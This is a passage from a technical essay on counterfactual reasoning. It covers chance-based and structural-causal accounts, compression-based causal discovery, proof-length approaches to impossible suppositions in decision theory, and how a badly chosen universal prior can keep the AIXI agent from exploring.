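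Radioactive decay makes the problem worse. Suppose a tritium atom that is still intact had decayed last year. The last second of the year is the least likely second for it to have decayed, yet the ranking counts worlds where it decayed then as the closest. A defender could require "a lot" of exact match instead of as much as possible. Hájek points out that Lewis uses this weaker wording elsewhere in the same article. It removes the preference for New Year's Eve, although "a lot" is vague.

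The weaker wording does not answer Hájek's more general objection, which applies to any account on which only the closest worlds matter. Suppose a coin is never tossed. On any ordering that puts the worlds where it is tossed and lands heads closer than those where it lands tails, "if it had been tossed, it would have landed heads" is true, even though tails would have had a chance of one half. Hájek's other example is "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy." If the worlds where we are in Rome are closer, perhaps because Rome is easier to reach, the sentence is true, but nearly everyone he asked called it false. The objection still applies if algorithmic distance replaces similarity.

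If the laws are chancy, a perfect cover-up could happen by luck without any miracle. As Hájek recounts, Lewis therefore added that remarkable coincidences, which he called quasi-miracles, also make a world less similar to ours. J. Robert G. Williams later replaced "remarkable" with a mathematical standard, on which outcomes that are not random count against similarity. On this standard, a thousand heads in a row makes a world remote, whereas algorithmic distance treats that world as close because a short program can produce the sequence.

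But this version also proves too much. The universe can be divided into a huge number of small regions. On Williams's account, if somebody had blinked at a moment when they did not, nothing atypical would have happened in any particular region. It follows that nothing atypical would have happened anywhere, and Hájek points out that this would itself be very atypical.

He proposes to replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if A, then C" is true exactly when

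$$\text{ch}_t(C \mid A) = 1,$$

where $t$ is a time shortly before A would have happened, when things could still have gone either way. This is demanding. "If I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is strictly false, because there was a tiny chance of a freak updraft. Hájek accepts this and says that such sentences are close enough to the truth for ordinary purposes. Hannes Leitgeb requires only a very high chance.

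An account based on chance fits well with universal priors, since environments supply probabilities and the account needs no ordering of worlds. Program length then matters only for the environments' weights. But the account gives an unwelcome answer about the bettor who chose tails just before a fair coin landed heads. It implies that "a bet on heads would have won" is false, because such a bet had a one-half chance of winning when the bettor chose. The usual answer that the sentence is true depends on the causal fact that the bet does not affect the toss.

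Huber (2023), in *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, gives causes a similar role. He uses the most normal worlds instead of the most similar ones, and he suggests that different kinds of counterfactual have the same truth conditions but differ in what we hold fixed. For causal counterfactuals, we hold fixed the causal structure and whatever lies causally upstream of the antecedent. When we reason backwards from a changed present to a changed past, we hold fixed only the causal structure.

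### Inferring the noise, changing an equation, recomputing

A structural causal model states what to hold fixed. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, defines it as a set of variables with three ingredients. A graph without cycles shows which variables directly cause which. An equation

$$X_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } X_i,\; U_i)$$

gives the value of each variable, where $U_i$ is a noise term standing for everything else that affects it. Finally, there are probabilities for the noise terms.

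Judea Pearl, who developed the theory, answers a counterfactual question in three steps. First, he uses what actually happened to infer the noise, or at least to update its probabilities. Second, he replaces the equation for the variable in the antecedent with the supposed value. Third, he recomputes everything else, keeping the other equations and the noise unchanged.

In the bettor's case, the noise is the side on which the coin lands, and the equation is "the bet wins if it matches that side". The bettor chose tails and lost, so the coin landed heads. If we change the bet to heads and keep the coin as it is, the recomputed result is a win.

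The dealer who keeps separate coins for bets on heads and bets on tails needs a different model, with one noise term for each coin. We can infer from the lost bet on tails how the tails-bet coin landed, but we learn nothing about the other coin. If we change the bet to heads, the chance of winning is therefore one half. So we can distinguish the two dealers with a structural causal model, but not with an environment.

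The method also handles Fine's case by replacing the equation for the button with "pressed", leaving the equations for the wires and missiles alone, and recomputing. The result is war if the wires work. If the model includes a small probability of a faulty wire, the probability of war is the probability that the wires work, because nobody actually sent a signal that could have revealed whether there was a fault. The change to the button's equation resembles Lewis's small miracle, but the method doesn't require comparing the result with other worlds.

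All of this relies on having the right equations. Program length can help choose between models. A prior can weight causal models as the universal prior weights environments, by the number of bits it takes to describe each model's graph, equations and noise probabilities. The reasoner then averages the models' answers. Program length now measures how simple a causal account of the actual world is, rather than the distance to another world.

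### Causal structure from compression

Researchers already use description length to infer causes. Statistics alone often can't tell which of two correlated variables causes the other, since both directions may fit the same probabilities. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, try to get further by asking how much information two objects share:

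$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y),$$

up to a constant. This is the number of bits saved by describing $x$ and $y$ together. If the saving is large, they infer that one object influenced the other or that something influenced both. The length of a shared passage is not enough. If two people write down the same thousand bits, we might suspect that they conferred, but not if the bits turn out to be the binary digits of π. A short program produces those, so the two people share very little information.

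Their algorithmic Markov condition extends this to many objects. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the things it does not affect must provide no further information about it. An equivalent condition is that the shortest description of all the objects together is as long as the shortest descriptions of each object from its causes, added up:

$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_j K(x_j \mid \text{causes of } x_j),$$

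again up to a constant, and with the causes in their most compressed form.

This condition can't determine the direction between just two objects. In *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021), Alexander Marx and Jilles Vreeken explain that describing $x$ first and then $y$ from $x$ takes as many bits, up to a constant, as doing it the other way round. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add the assumption that the probabilities of the cause contain no information about the mechanism that turns it into the effect. If nobody adjusted one to suit the other, describing them together should not save bits.

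Suppose a switch has two positions, $X = -1$ and $X = 1$, each with probability one half. A measurement $Y$ has a bell curve of width σ around $\mu + \lambda X$, so its overall distribution has two humps. If the switch is the cause, the description needs three numbers, μ, λ and σ. If the measurement is the cause, describing the two humps already takes all three. The switch then depends on the measurement through an S-shaped curve, which takes two more numbers, its position and its steepness. To match the humps, the position has to be μ and the steepness has to be fixed by $\lambda/\sigma^2$, but nothing in this causal story explains why they would be. At 20 bits per number, the total is 60 bits with the switch as the cause and 100 with the measurement as the cause.

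The 40-bit difference comes from specifying the same information twice. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the total for one direction is never more than about double the total for the other. If the shorter description has 60 bits, the difference is at most about 60 bits, too small to guarantee the same ranking on machines with 200-bit compilers. The choice of machine matters least for elaborate mechanisms, where the difference can be large.

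They acknowledge that their constants depend on the machine, and they don't fix a threshold for how much shared information is significant. Causal conclusions also depend on background knowledge. For example, the genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human. Only information they share beyond a description of the human genome suggests a closer relationship.

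Practical methods approximate $K$ with the minimum description length principle, which measures description lengths within a chosen class of models. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) uses a class of functions and selects the causal direction with the shorter description. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that Marx and Vreeken's version needs a well-defined class of models, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't, and that it describes a sample of data instead of the underlying probabilities. The approximation is good only if the class is rich enough to contain the real mechanism and the sample is representative.

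The model class has the same role here as the reference machine, and researchers have to choose it openly. They can also test their choice on pairs where the cause is already known. This is an advantage over arguing about which universal machine is natural, but it is limited to questions whose answers someone can check.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

Some causal models can't be told apart even with unlimited data of this kind. Emadi gives a simple example. Let $X$ and $U$ be independent fair coin tosses. In model A, $Y = U$. In model B, $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, which is 1 when $X$ and $U$ differ and 0 otherwise.

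Suppose $X$ is a treatment that doctors assign by tossing a coin, $Y = 1$ means the patient recovers, and $U$ is a hidden trait that half of all patients have.

| Hidden trait | Untreated, A or B | Treated, A | Treated, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U = 0$ | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers |
| $U = 1$ | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |

The treatment has no effect on anyone under model A, but under model B it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. In a trial of any size, half of each group recovers under either model. Setting $Y$ directly doesn't distinguish the models either, because $X$ remains a fair coin toss. Emadi proves that the two models agree on every observation and every experiment that fixes $X$, $Y$ or both.

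Suppose an untreated patient recovered, so $X = 0$ and $Y = 1$. Both models then imply that $U = 1$. To find out whether she would have recovered with the treatment, we change $X$ to 1 and recompute $Y$. Under A, $Y$ is still 1, so she would have recovered with the treatment too. Under B, $Y = 1 \text{ xor } 1 = 0$, so the treatment would have kept her ill.

Both models give the same probability to all the data, so updating by Bayes's rule leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, even after a million patients. If the program for A is 5 bits shorter on machine $U_1$, the prior odds are $2^5$, or 32 to 1, in favor of A, and the probability that she would have recovered is 32/33, or about 97%.

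A variant of the bit-flipping machine, $U_2$, reverses this. It runs programs as $U_1$ does, but whenever a program describes a mechanism for $Y$, it combines the result with $X$ by xor. The programs for A and B then swap, so B is 5 bits shorter on $U_2$, the odds are 32 to 1 in B's favor, and the probability that she would have recovered is about 3%. The convergence theorems guarantee that users of the two machines agree on every forecast about future patients, but not that they agree on whether this patient would have recovered.

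In model A, changing the treatment doesn't affect whether the patient recovers, while in model B it doesn't affect whether treatment and recovery match. A person who thinks in terms of recovery finds A simpler, but someone who thinks in terms of matching could find B simpler, much as with green and grue.

Other methods for choosing a causal model don't settle the matter. Compressing the probabilities can't separate A from B, because both models give the same ones. Many programs for inferring causes rely on faithfulness, a preference for graphs that account for every observed independence. This favours A, which has no arrow between $X$ and $Y$, because the two are independent in the trial. Janzing and Schölkopf give the usual justification, that a causal link leaves its variables independent only by an exact coincidence. In model B, the coincidence is that precisely half of all patients have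 the trait. But A also requires precisely half to have it, because half the patients recover in both groups, so the coincidence is no evidence for A.

The problem also arises without a fair coin. If 60% of patients recover in both groups, the treatment may affect nobody. It may also be that 20% recover regardless, 40% only with the treatment, and 40% only without it.

Emadi extends the example to $m$ independent pairs of variables, each of which can follow either mechanism. This gives $2^m$ models that agree on all observations and experiments, and for most of them the counterfactual answers take about $m$ extra bits to describe. With a thousand treatments, a universal prior gives the pattern "A every time" far more weight than any typical mixture of As and Bs, because a program has to list the mixture. But there are nearly $2^{1000}$ mixtures, and their combined weight can rival that of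 the uniform pattern. So even the question of whether all the treatments work the same way may depend on a few bits.

### Measuring the mechanism

The best reply is that researchers can study more than $X$ and $Y$. Emadi's proof covers experiments that fix the observed variables, but not interventions on the noise. If the hidden trait is a gene, doctors can test for it and look at the treated patients who have it. All of these patients recover under A, and none recover under B.

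The test need not be perfect. If it detects the trait correctly 90% of the time, each treated patient's result favours the true model by 9 to 1. Two patients' results favour it by 81 to 1, which is enough to overcome prior odds of 32 to 1 against that model, and three favour it by 729 to 1. Doctors may not need to test anyone if they can change how common the trait is. If they raise it to 60% of patients, A predicts 60% recovery in both groups, while B predicts 60% without the treatment and 40% with it.

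Doctors can apply what they learn from new patients to the earlier one. Once they know the mechanism, they can infer her trait from her treatment and recovery, then use the three steps to get the answer. We handle most everyday counterfactuals this way. We trust our judgment about the bettor because anyone can see whether the dealer uses one coin or two, and program length hardly matters.

The reply works only if there is something to measure, such as a hidden trait that determines whether a patient recovers. Suppose instead that recovery is pure chance. Then $U$ is only a device in the equations, and the laws fix only each patient's chance of recovery, which is one half with or without treatment. On Hájek's account, "she would have recovered" and "she would have stayed ill" are then both false. If he is right, a prior that assigns 97% to either statement assigns it to a false one. Anyone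 who insists that there is a fact about what would have happened has to accept that no experiment can reveal it.

Some noise may also remain after everything detectable has been measured. Suppose the gene determines the outcome for 90% of patients, while the rest recover or stay ill for reasons nobody can detect. For the remaining 10%, the treatment may have no effect, or it may cure some and harm as many others. A larger trial would not distinguish these possibilities, so the answer for those patients still depends on the prior.

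## The view that proof length orders logically impossible suppositions

A patient who went without a treatment could have had it, but a deterministic program that returns 2 on some input could not have returned 1 on that input. The claim that it returns 1 is false in every possible world, just as "7 is even" is. Some decision theories nevertheless require us to work out what would follow if the program did return 1. Several researchers have tried to do this by comparing the lengths of proofs, much as others compare the lengths of programs.

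### Why a decision theory would ask

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical deterministic programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory varies one program's action while holding the other's fixed. If the other program cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating yields an expected $2p$ and defecting yields an expected $2p + 1$, so both programs defect and each gets 1.

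Copies of one algorithm can't give different outputs, so Soares and Fallenstein think each copy should ask what would happen if the algorithm returned "cooperate", and what would happen if it returned "defect". An agent that uses updateless decision theory asks questions of this kind. The algorithm returns only one of the two, so at least one of the questions has an impossible premise.

The closest-worlds theory makes every conditional with an impossible antecedent true, so it can't rank the options. Conditional probability can't rank them either, because the probability of a payoff given an output is the probability of both divided by the probability of the output. If the program certainly won't give that output, this is zero divided by zero.

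Another idea is for the program to search for proofs of sentences like "if my output is $a$, the payoff is $u$", and pick the output with the best proven payoff. It can use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe what programs do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program can prove that cooperating gives a payoff of 2, because its copy will do the same.

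In ordinary logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns Low, in a setting where High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". A search that starts with the highest payoff and tries Med before High will find the proof of that sentence and recommend Med.

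A program that analyses itself can avoid such proofs. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* first looks for a proven payoff for each action, then searches for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. The second search therefore can't succeed if the theory proves only truths. This stops the agent from rejecting an action because of a short proof that it won't take it, but it doesn't show that the remaining implications describe what would have happened.

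### Garrabrant's conjecture

In May 2015, at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, Scott Garrabrant suggested that proof length could separate real counterfactual consequences from empty ones. He conjectured that ψ is a real counterfactual consequence of φ when the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ".

The conditional "if 7 were even, two people could share seven coins equally" has a one-step proof, because an even number is one that divides into two equal parts. To prove that they could not share the coins equally, we have to show that 7 is odd and use the contradiction. A proof that draws out what a supposition implies is usually shorter than one that refutes the supposition.

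Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. He had no definition of a real counterfactual consequence, only examples on which he expected people to agree. He provisionally took "much shorter" to mean half the length. He declined to name a proof system because a sentence with no proof in PA might have a short proof in a stronger theory, and that proof might be why people accept or reject the counterfactual. He offered only a sufficient condition, so there could be real consequences without short proofs.

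### The agent and the consistency of arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample. The version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has an agent with two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. Action 2 yields 5. The agent searches for a proof in PA that action 1 yields 10, then takes action 1 if there is one and action 2 otherwise.

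Since PA is consistent (as nearly all mathematicians believe), it seems clear that the agent would have got 10 by taking action 1. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. By its code, PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
2. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes action 1.
3. Putting these together, PA proves that the payoff is 10. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
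4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory like PA can't prove its own consistency. So PA is inconsistent.
5. Action 1 pays 0 if PA is inconsistent, so the agent gets 0.

PA can carry out every step. It can't prove the opposite, that action 1 would not pay 0, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the search would trivially succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. So only the implication that action 1 would pay 0 has a proof, and the difference in length is as large as it could be. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5, but the conjecture implies that if it had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would even have been inconsistent.

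*Troll Bridge* retells the problem as a story. A traveller wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the traveller crosses for a bad reason. The traveller proves that crossing would show their reasoning to be unsound, concludes that the bridge would explode, and does not cross.

Even when both implications have proofs, the wrong one can have the shorter proof. Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of at most $n$ symbols. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with $\log n$, roughly the number of digits needed to write $n$. PA now also proves that action 1 yields 10, by simulating the agent and showing that it doesn't take action 1. But that proof must be longer than $n$ symbols, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. With a limit of a billion symbols, the wrong proof is far shorter than the right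 one.

Eisenstat locates the mistake in step 1, which reasons from the action back to the proof search that caused it. In a structural causal model, we would replace the equation for the action and leave its causes unchanged. In logic, however, a valid argument may run from effect to cause.

One could defend the conjecture by saying that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. We are confident that PA is consistent, but someone who reasons only with PA's axioms can't prove it. Perhaps for that person, PA would be inconsistent if action 1 were taken. But ignorance should leave the payoff open between 0 and 10, whereas the proof gives a definite 0. To accept that 0 as the counterfactual payoff, we would have to believe that a program could make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing an action.

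### Adding what we know to the premises

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by starting from premises that contradict each other. Let $d(\varphi)$ be the length of the shortest proof of φ from the chosen premises, and define

$$v(\varphi) = \frac{d(\neg\varphi)}{d(\varphi) + d(\neg\varphi)},$$

where $\neg\varphi$ is the negation of φ. If φ has a proof of 50 lines and its negation needs 950, then $v(\varphi) = 0.95$. Inconsistent premises prove everything eventually, so both lengths are finite and the comparison makes sense.

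For Eisenstat's agent, the premises are PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and the statement that the agent takes action 1. They are inconsistent because the agent really takes action 2. A proof from them that the payoff is 10 takes only a few lines, because it just applies the payoff rule and the two added premises. A proof that the payoff is 0 would have to include the reasoning behind Gödel's theorem. So 10 gets a value near 1, as it should.

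The values are least informative when the supposition is absurd. If the premises lead to a contradiction in nine lines, every sentence has a proof about that long, and no value can be much above 0.9 or below 0.1. This seems right for some cases. A mathematician can say a lot about how mathematics would look if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the proof refuting that supposition is so long, but much less about a world where 7 is even. But mathematicians also reasoned coherently with naive set theory, whose axioms lead to Russell's paradox in a few lines.

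Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well. It uses sentences that are easy to write down but hard to evaluate. Let X be a false sentence of arithmetic whose shortest disproof is extremely long. An agent takes action 1 if PA has a proof of X below some length, and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 yields a utility of 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. X is false whatever the agent does, so action 1 would have yielded 0. Take as premises that PA proves only truths and that the agent takes action 1. It follows in a few lines that PA proves X, so X is true and the utility is 10. Any proof that the utility is 0 has to refute X or work through the agent's entire search. As before, the wrong answer has the shorter proof, and that proof reasons backwards from the action to the fact that would have produced it.

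We can't forbid all reasoning of this kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the program reasons from its own output to the algorithm, and from the algorithm to the other copy's output. Updateless decision theory was designed to allow this reasoning. A satisfactory theory would have to permit the step from an action to a shared algorithm but block the step from an action to the truth of X, and proof length doesn't distinguish the two steps.

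### Theories built from random sentences

Garrabrant also tried an approach that doesn't use proof length. Abram Demski had proposed a prior over logical theories, defined by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. Garrabrant's variant starts with the supposition φ, which must be consistent on its own, without the axioms of arithmetic. It then repeatedly draws sentences, with the probability of a sentence of $\ell$ bits proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. It adds each sentence that is true of the actual whole numbers and consistent with φ and the sentences already added. The probability of ψ, supposing φ, is the chance that ψ follows from the theory built in the limit.

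Garrabrant proved that these are coherent probabilities and that φ gets probability 1. For any sentence, either it or its negation is true, and the process eventually draws the true one. The process adds that sentence if it is consistent with the theory so far; otherwise, the theory already implies its negation. So, with probability 1, the final theory decides every sentence.

He hoped, but did not prove, that a short proof of "if φ, then ψ" would make ψ likely. He reasoned that a short proof needs only a few simple truths besides φ, and that the process would probably add those before it drew anything that excluded ψ. He also saw an advantage over proof length, because the process checks whether sentences are consistent, not how long it takes to show it. Two proof systems that prove the same theorems therefore give the same probabilities.

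This process no longer depends on a proof system, but it still depends on a language. Let X and Y be two unrelated truths, and suppose that they are not both true. The process includes whichever it draws first and excludes the other. If X takes 20 bits to write and Y takes 23, and we ignore all other relevant sentences, X is eight times as likely as Y to come first. So X stays true with a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. A notation that swaps the two lengths reduces this to about 11%.

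The process also needs to know which sentences are true, which no program can decide in general. Garrabrant suggested using PA's theorems instead of all the truths. But according to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, if someone updates a computable prior over logic on proven sentences in the ordinary Bayesian way, an adversary who chooses the order of the sentences can make a belief rise and fall forever while telling only truths. Eisenstat found a prior and a way of updating it that converge despite such an adversary. However, convergence as true sentences come in doesn't determine what to believe on the supposition of a false one.

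### Counterfactual Induction

Logical induction, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, treats probabilities of sentences as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. It handles unlikely suppositions badly because once a sentence has a price near zero, traders can cheaply distort probabilities conditional on it. *Counterfactual Induction* modifies the algorithm so that it prices sentences separately for each supposition, using the lengths of disproofs.

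Let $A$ be the supposition, and $V_A(\varphi)$ the value of φ in the imaginary situation where $A$ holds. The main condition is, roughly,

$$V_A(\varphi) \le \frac{\text{length of the shortest disproof of } A \text{ and } \varphi \text{ together}}{\text{length of the shortest disproof of } A}.$$

If $A$ takes 1,000 lines to refute but $A$ and φ together take only 100, then φ fits badly with the supposition and gets a value of at most 0.1. (The exact version divides by the length of the shortest disproof of $A$ together with any sentence that follows from it by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".) The values of φ and its negation must add to 1, so the negation gets at least 0.9. The supposition itself has value 1, sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic have equal values, and the value of "φ or ψ" is never more than the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

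According to the post, values that meet all these conditions except the last always exist if propositional logic alone can't refute $A$. The post leaves open whether they can always meet the last one too. The values can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four outcomes occurs, and every set of one, two or three of them has a value of 1/2. The values of the four sets of three outcomes add up to 2, but any probabilities for these sets would add up to 3, because each outcome belongs to three of them. A market whose prices had to be probabilities would therefore lose 1 to a trader who bet against all four sets.

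This gives definite rules for reasoning about impossible situations, but they don't give the right answer about Eisenstat's agent. In the version with limited search, a short argument refutes "the agent takes action 1 and gets 10", while refuting "the agent takes action 1" by itself takes more than about $n$ symbols. The bound therefore forces the value assigned to a payoff of 10 to be almost zero. Where adding φ or its negation doesn't shorten the disproof of $A$, the bound allows any values for φ and its negation that add up to 1.

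### The coin and the guess

Suppose someone guesses heads and a fair coin lands tails. How the coin would have landed if they had guessed tails depends on what we hold fixed. The obvious choice is to hold the coin fixed, so it still lands tails. We could instead hold fixed whether the guess and the coin differ, written "coin xor guess". They do differ, so if the guess had been tails, the coin would have landed heads.

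As with Emadi's two models of a treatment, the joint probabilities don't determine whether to hold the coin or "coin xor guess" fixed. If the guesser also picks at random, the guess is independent of each.

For a real coin, physics can settle whether a different guess would have changed the result. If a deterministic program instead guesses the parity of some remote digit of π, a reasoner who has computed neither the guess nor the digit may give each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. We still want to say that a different guess would not have changed the digit, but there is no physical mechanism to measure, and methods such as logical induction supply only the joint probabilities.

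One suggestion is to hold the simpler term fixed. Which term is simpler depends on the vocabulary, as with green and grue. The coin seems simpler than "coin xor guess" because the second is defined in terms of the first. But if we had a basic word, say "clash", for whether the coin and the guess differ, the coin would be the compound term, "clash xor guess". The person who made the suggestion conceded that the ordering is arbitrary in this sense, but thought it more important to have some fixed ordering, so that nobody treats each of two facts as depending on the other.

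In *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, Garrabrant proved a related result about rules that take each sentence to the world that would result if it were true, where a world is any set of sentences, consistent or not. One kind of rule ranks worlds and chooses the best one that contains the supposition, roughly as Stalnaker and Lewis do. Another kind arranges sentences in a causal graph without cycles and lets changes spread only along its arrows. Garrabrant showed that any rule of one kind is also a rule of the other, so choosing a causal structure for logical suppositions does not avoid the problem of ordering worlds. He also showed that neither kind could give the right answers if two sentences were each a counterfactual consequence of the other but led to different worlds. He left open whether such a pair exists.

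### Whether proof lengths have an invariance theorem

Comparing proof lengths requires a choice of axioms and rules, just as comparing program lengths requires a choice of reference machine. In Eisenstat's first case, the choice of axioms determines the result. With PA's axioms alone, supposing that the agent takes action 1 leads to a payoff of 0. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, we can prove a payoff of 10 in a few lines, while proving a payoff of 0 still requires Gödel's theorem.

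The choice of axioms can change the length of a proof even when it leaves every theorem unchanged. PA proves "if 7 is even, then 11 is even", since 7 is not even. If we add this sentence as an axiom, nothing new becomes provable, but the sentence now has a one-line proof. Similarly, Müller's machine $U_{\text{bad}}$ gave a random string a one-bit program.

For programs, the invariance theorem limits the effect of such tricks to a constant, the length of a compiler. The counterpart of a compiler would be a proof in PA that all the other system's theorems are true. A proof in PA could then verify the other system's proof and derive its conclusion. But if the other system contains PA, the counterpart of the compiler would also show that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

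A short argument shows that no computable bound can replace the constant, at least when the axioms differ. Let C be the sentence "PA is consistent", and compare PA with the stronger theory PA + C. For any sentence ψ, PA + C proves "C or ψ" almost immediately, because C is an axiom. PA proves "C or ψ" exactly when ψ follows from PA and the denial of C. Suppose some computable function limited how much longer PA's proofs could be. We could then decide whether ψ follows from PA and the denial of C by searching PA's proofs up to that limit for a proof of "C or ψ". But no program can decide what follows from a consistent set of axioms that includes PA. So for any computable limit, adding C shortens the proofs of some theorems of PA by more than that limit.

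The logician Harvey Friedman gives an example from set theory in *More Friedman/Carniero*. He doesn't believe that ZFC, the standard axioms for sets, is inconsistent. But if it were, he says, the shortest proof of a contradiction could be enormous in ZFC and quite short in NBG, a theory that proves the same theorems about sets.

The prospects are better for propositional logic. The closest equivalent to a universal machine would be an optimal proof system, one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Nobody knows whether one exists. Monroe (2023), in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, and Pavel Pudlák independently proved that if none exists, ruling out proofs of length $t$ is hard for every unprovable sentence. That would be awkward for Garrabrant's conjecture, which relies on the opposite implication having no short proof.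 We can exhibit a short proof of one implication once we have found it, but we may have no efficient way to show that the opposite implication lacks one.

Even a polynomial bound would preserve few comparisons of proof length. Suppose that moving between two systems can at most square the length of a shortest proof. Then an implication "if φ, then ψ" whose shortest proof has 100 lines in one system may need 10,000 in the other. To be sure that the opposite implication still needs more than 10,000 lines there, we would have to know that it needs more than 100 million in the first system, whereas 200 would have met Garrabrant's provisional standard for "much shorter".

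## Whether observation corrects beliefs about untaken actions

The agent with the lamp has pressed the left button ten times and never the right one. A single press would show what the right button does, which makes this case easier than that of the two treatment models, which no experiment on the observed variables can distinguish. But the agent decides whether to press the right button based on the same beliefs that pressing it would test.

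### What an agent learns from its own history

For a passive forecaster, enough data outweighs the choice of reference machine. AIXI has a similar guarantee, but only for its own behaviour. The value of a policy is the reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\pi$ be the policy that AIXI follows, $\xi$ its mixture and $\mu$ the true environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book that

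$$V_\xi^{\pi}(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as the history $h_t$ grows. This is on-policy convergence. AIXI learns what its own way of acting is worth, but the theorem covers no other policy.

As in the lamp example, if two environments disagree only about the right button, pressing the left one doesn't change the odds between them under Bayes's rule, however often the agent does it. AIXI will press the right button and find out if the expected gain justifies the risk, but such exploration isn't always enough. Leike and Hutter report a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI doesn't come to act optimally in every computable environment. They then give two constructions that show how badly it can behave with the wrong reference machine.

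Their indifference prior is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, coded 0 and 1. The machine first reads $m$ random bits, and it flips the agent's action at step $k$ whenever the $k$-th bit is 1. It then runs the rest of the program as usual. Whatever the agent does, the ordinary program receives the equivalent of a fair coin toss. All actions therefore look equally good throughout the agent's life, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Even seeing ten lit lamps would give it no reason to prefer the left button. But every program for this machine is longer than $m$ bits, so the machine is easy to dismiss for a lifetime of a million steps. The second construction needs far fewer bits.

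### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left", Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ does. Once the agent takes an action that departs from $\pi$, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell.

They then mix $\nu$ with the ordinary mixture, for some small positive number $\varepsilon$:

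$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The result is still a universal mixture because $\xi$ already gives positive weight to every environment in the class. Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$. By construction $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

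The history has cancelled out. The weight of $\nu$ is the same after a billion steps as before the first.

Two short calculations show what AIXI does with this prior. If it keeps following $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so it expects the ordinary value $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it deviates, $\nu$ gives it nothing, and the rest of the mixture can give it at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

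$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

So whenever the ordinary mixture values $\pi$ above $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bad environment holds 1/1.01 of the posterior weight, or about 99%, and the agent values deviating at 0.0099 at most. Suppose each left press gives a reward of 0.1 and each right press would give 1. As long as the ordinary mixture values pressing left above 0.01, the agent presses left. After a million presses, it predicts the left button's reward almost perfectly but still assigns a 99% probability to the right button being a trap. A single right press would give a reward of 1 and reduce that probability to zero, but the agent never presses right, so it gets a tenth of the reward it could.

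The machine behind this prior looks similar to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's count, it can run the original machine's programs with $\lceil -\log_2 0.01 \rceil = 7$ extra bits. The weight of 0.005 in the proof would correspond to 8 bits, but the proof leaves almost half of the available weight unused. One 7-bit version reads seven bits and, if they are all 1, runs the rest of its input as the original machine would. Otherwise it runs the bad environment. The bad environment then has 127/128 of the weight, so deviating is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008.

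Evidence about the actions the agent takes can free the agent from the dogma, but only when its current policy looks nearly worthless. If the payoff of the left button dropped to 0.001, the agent would come to expect less than 0.01 from pressing it. It would then have almost nothing to lose by trying the right button, and might do so.

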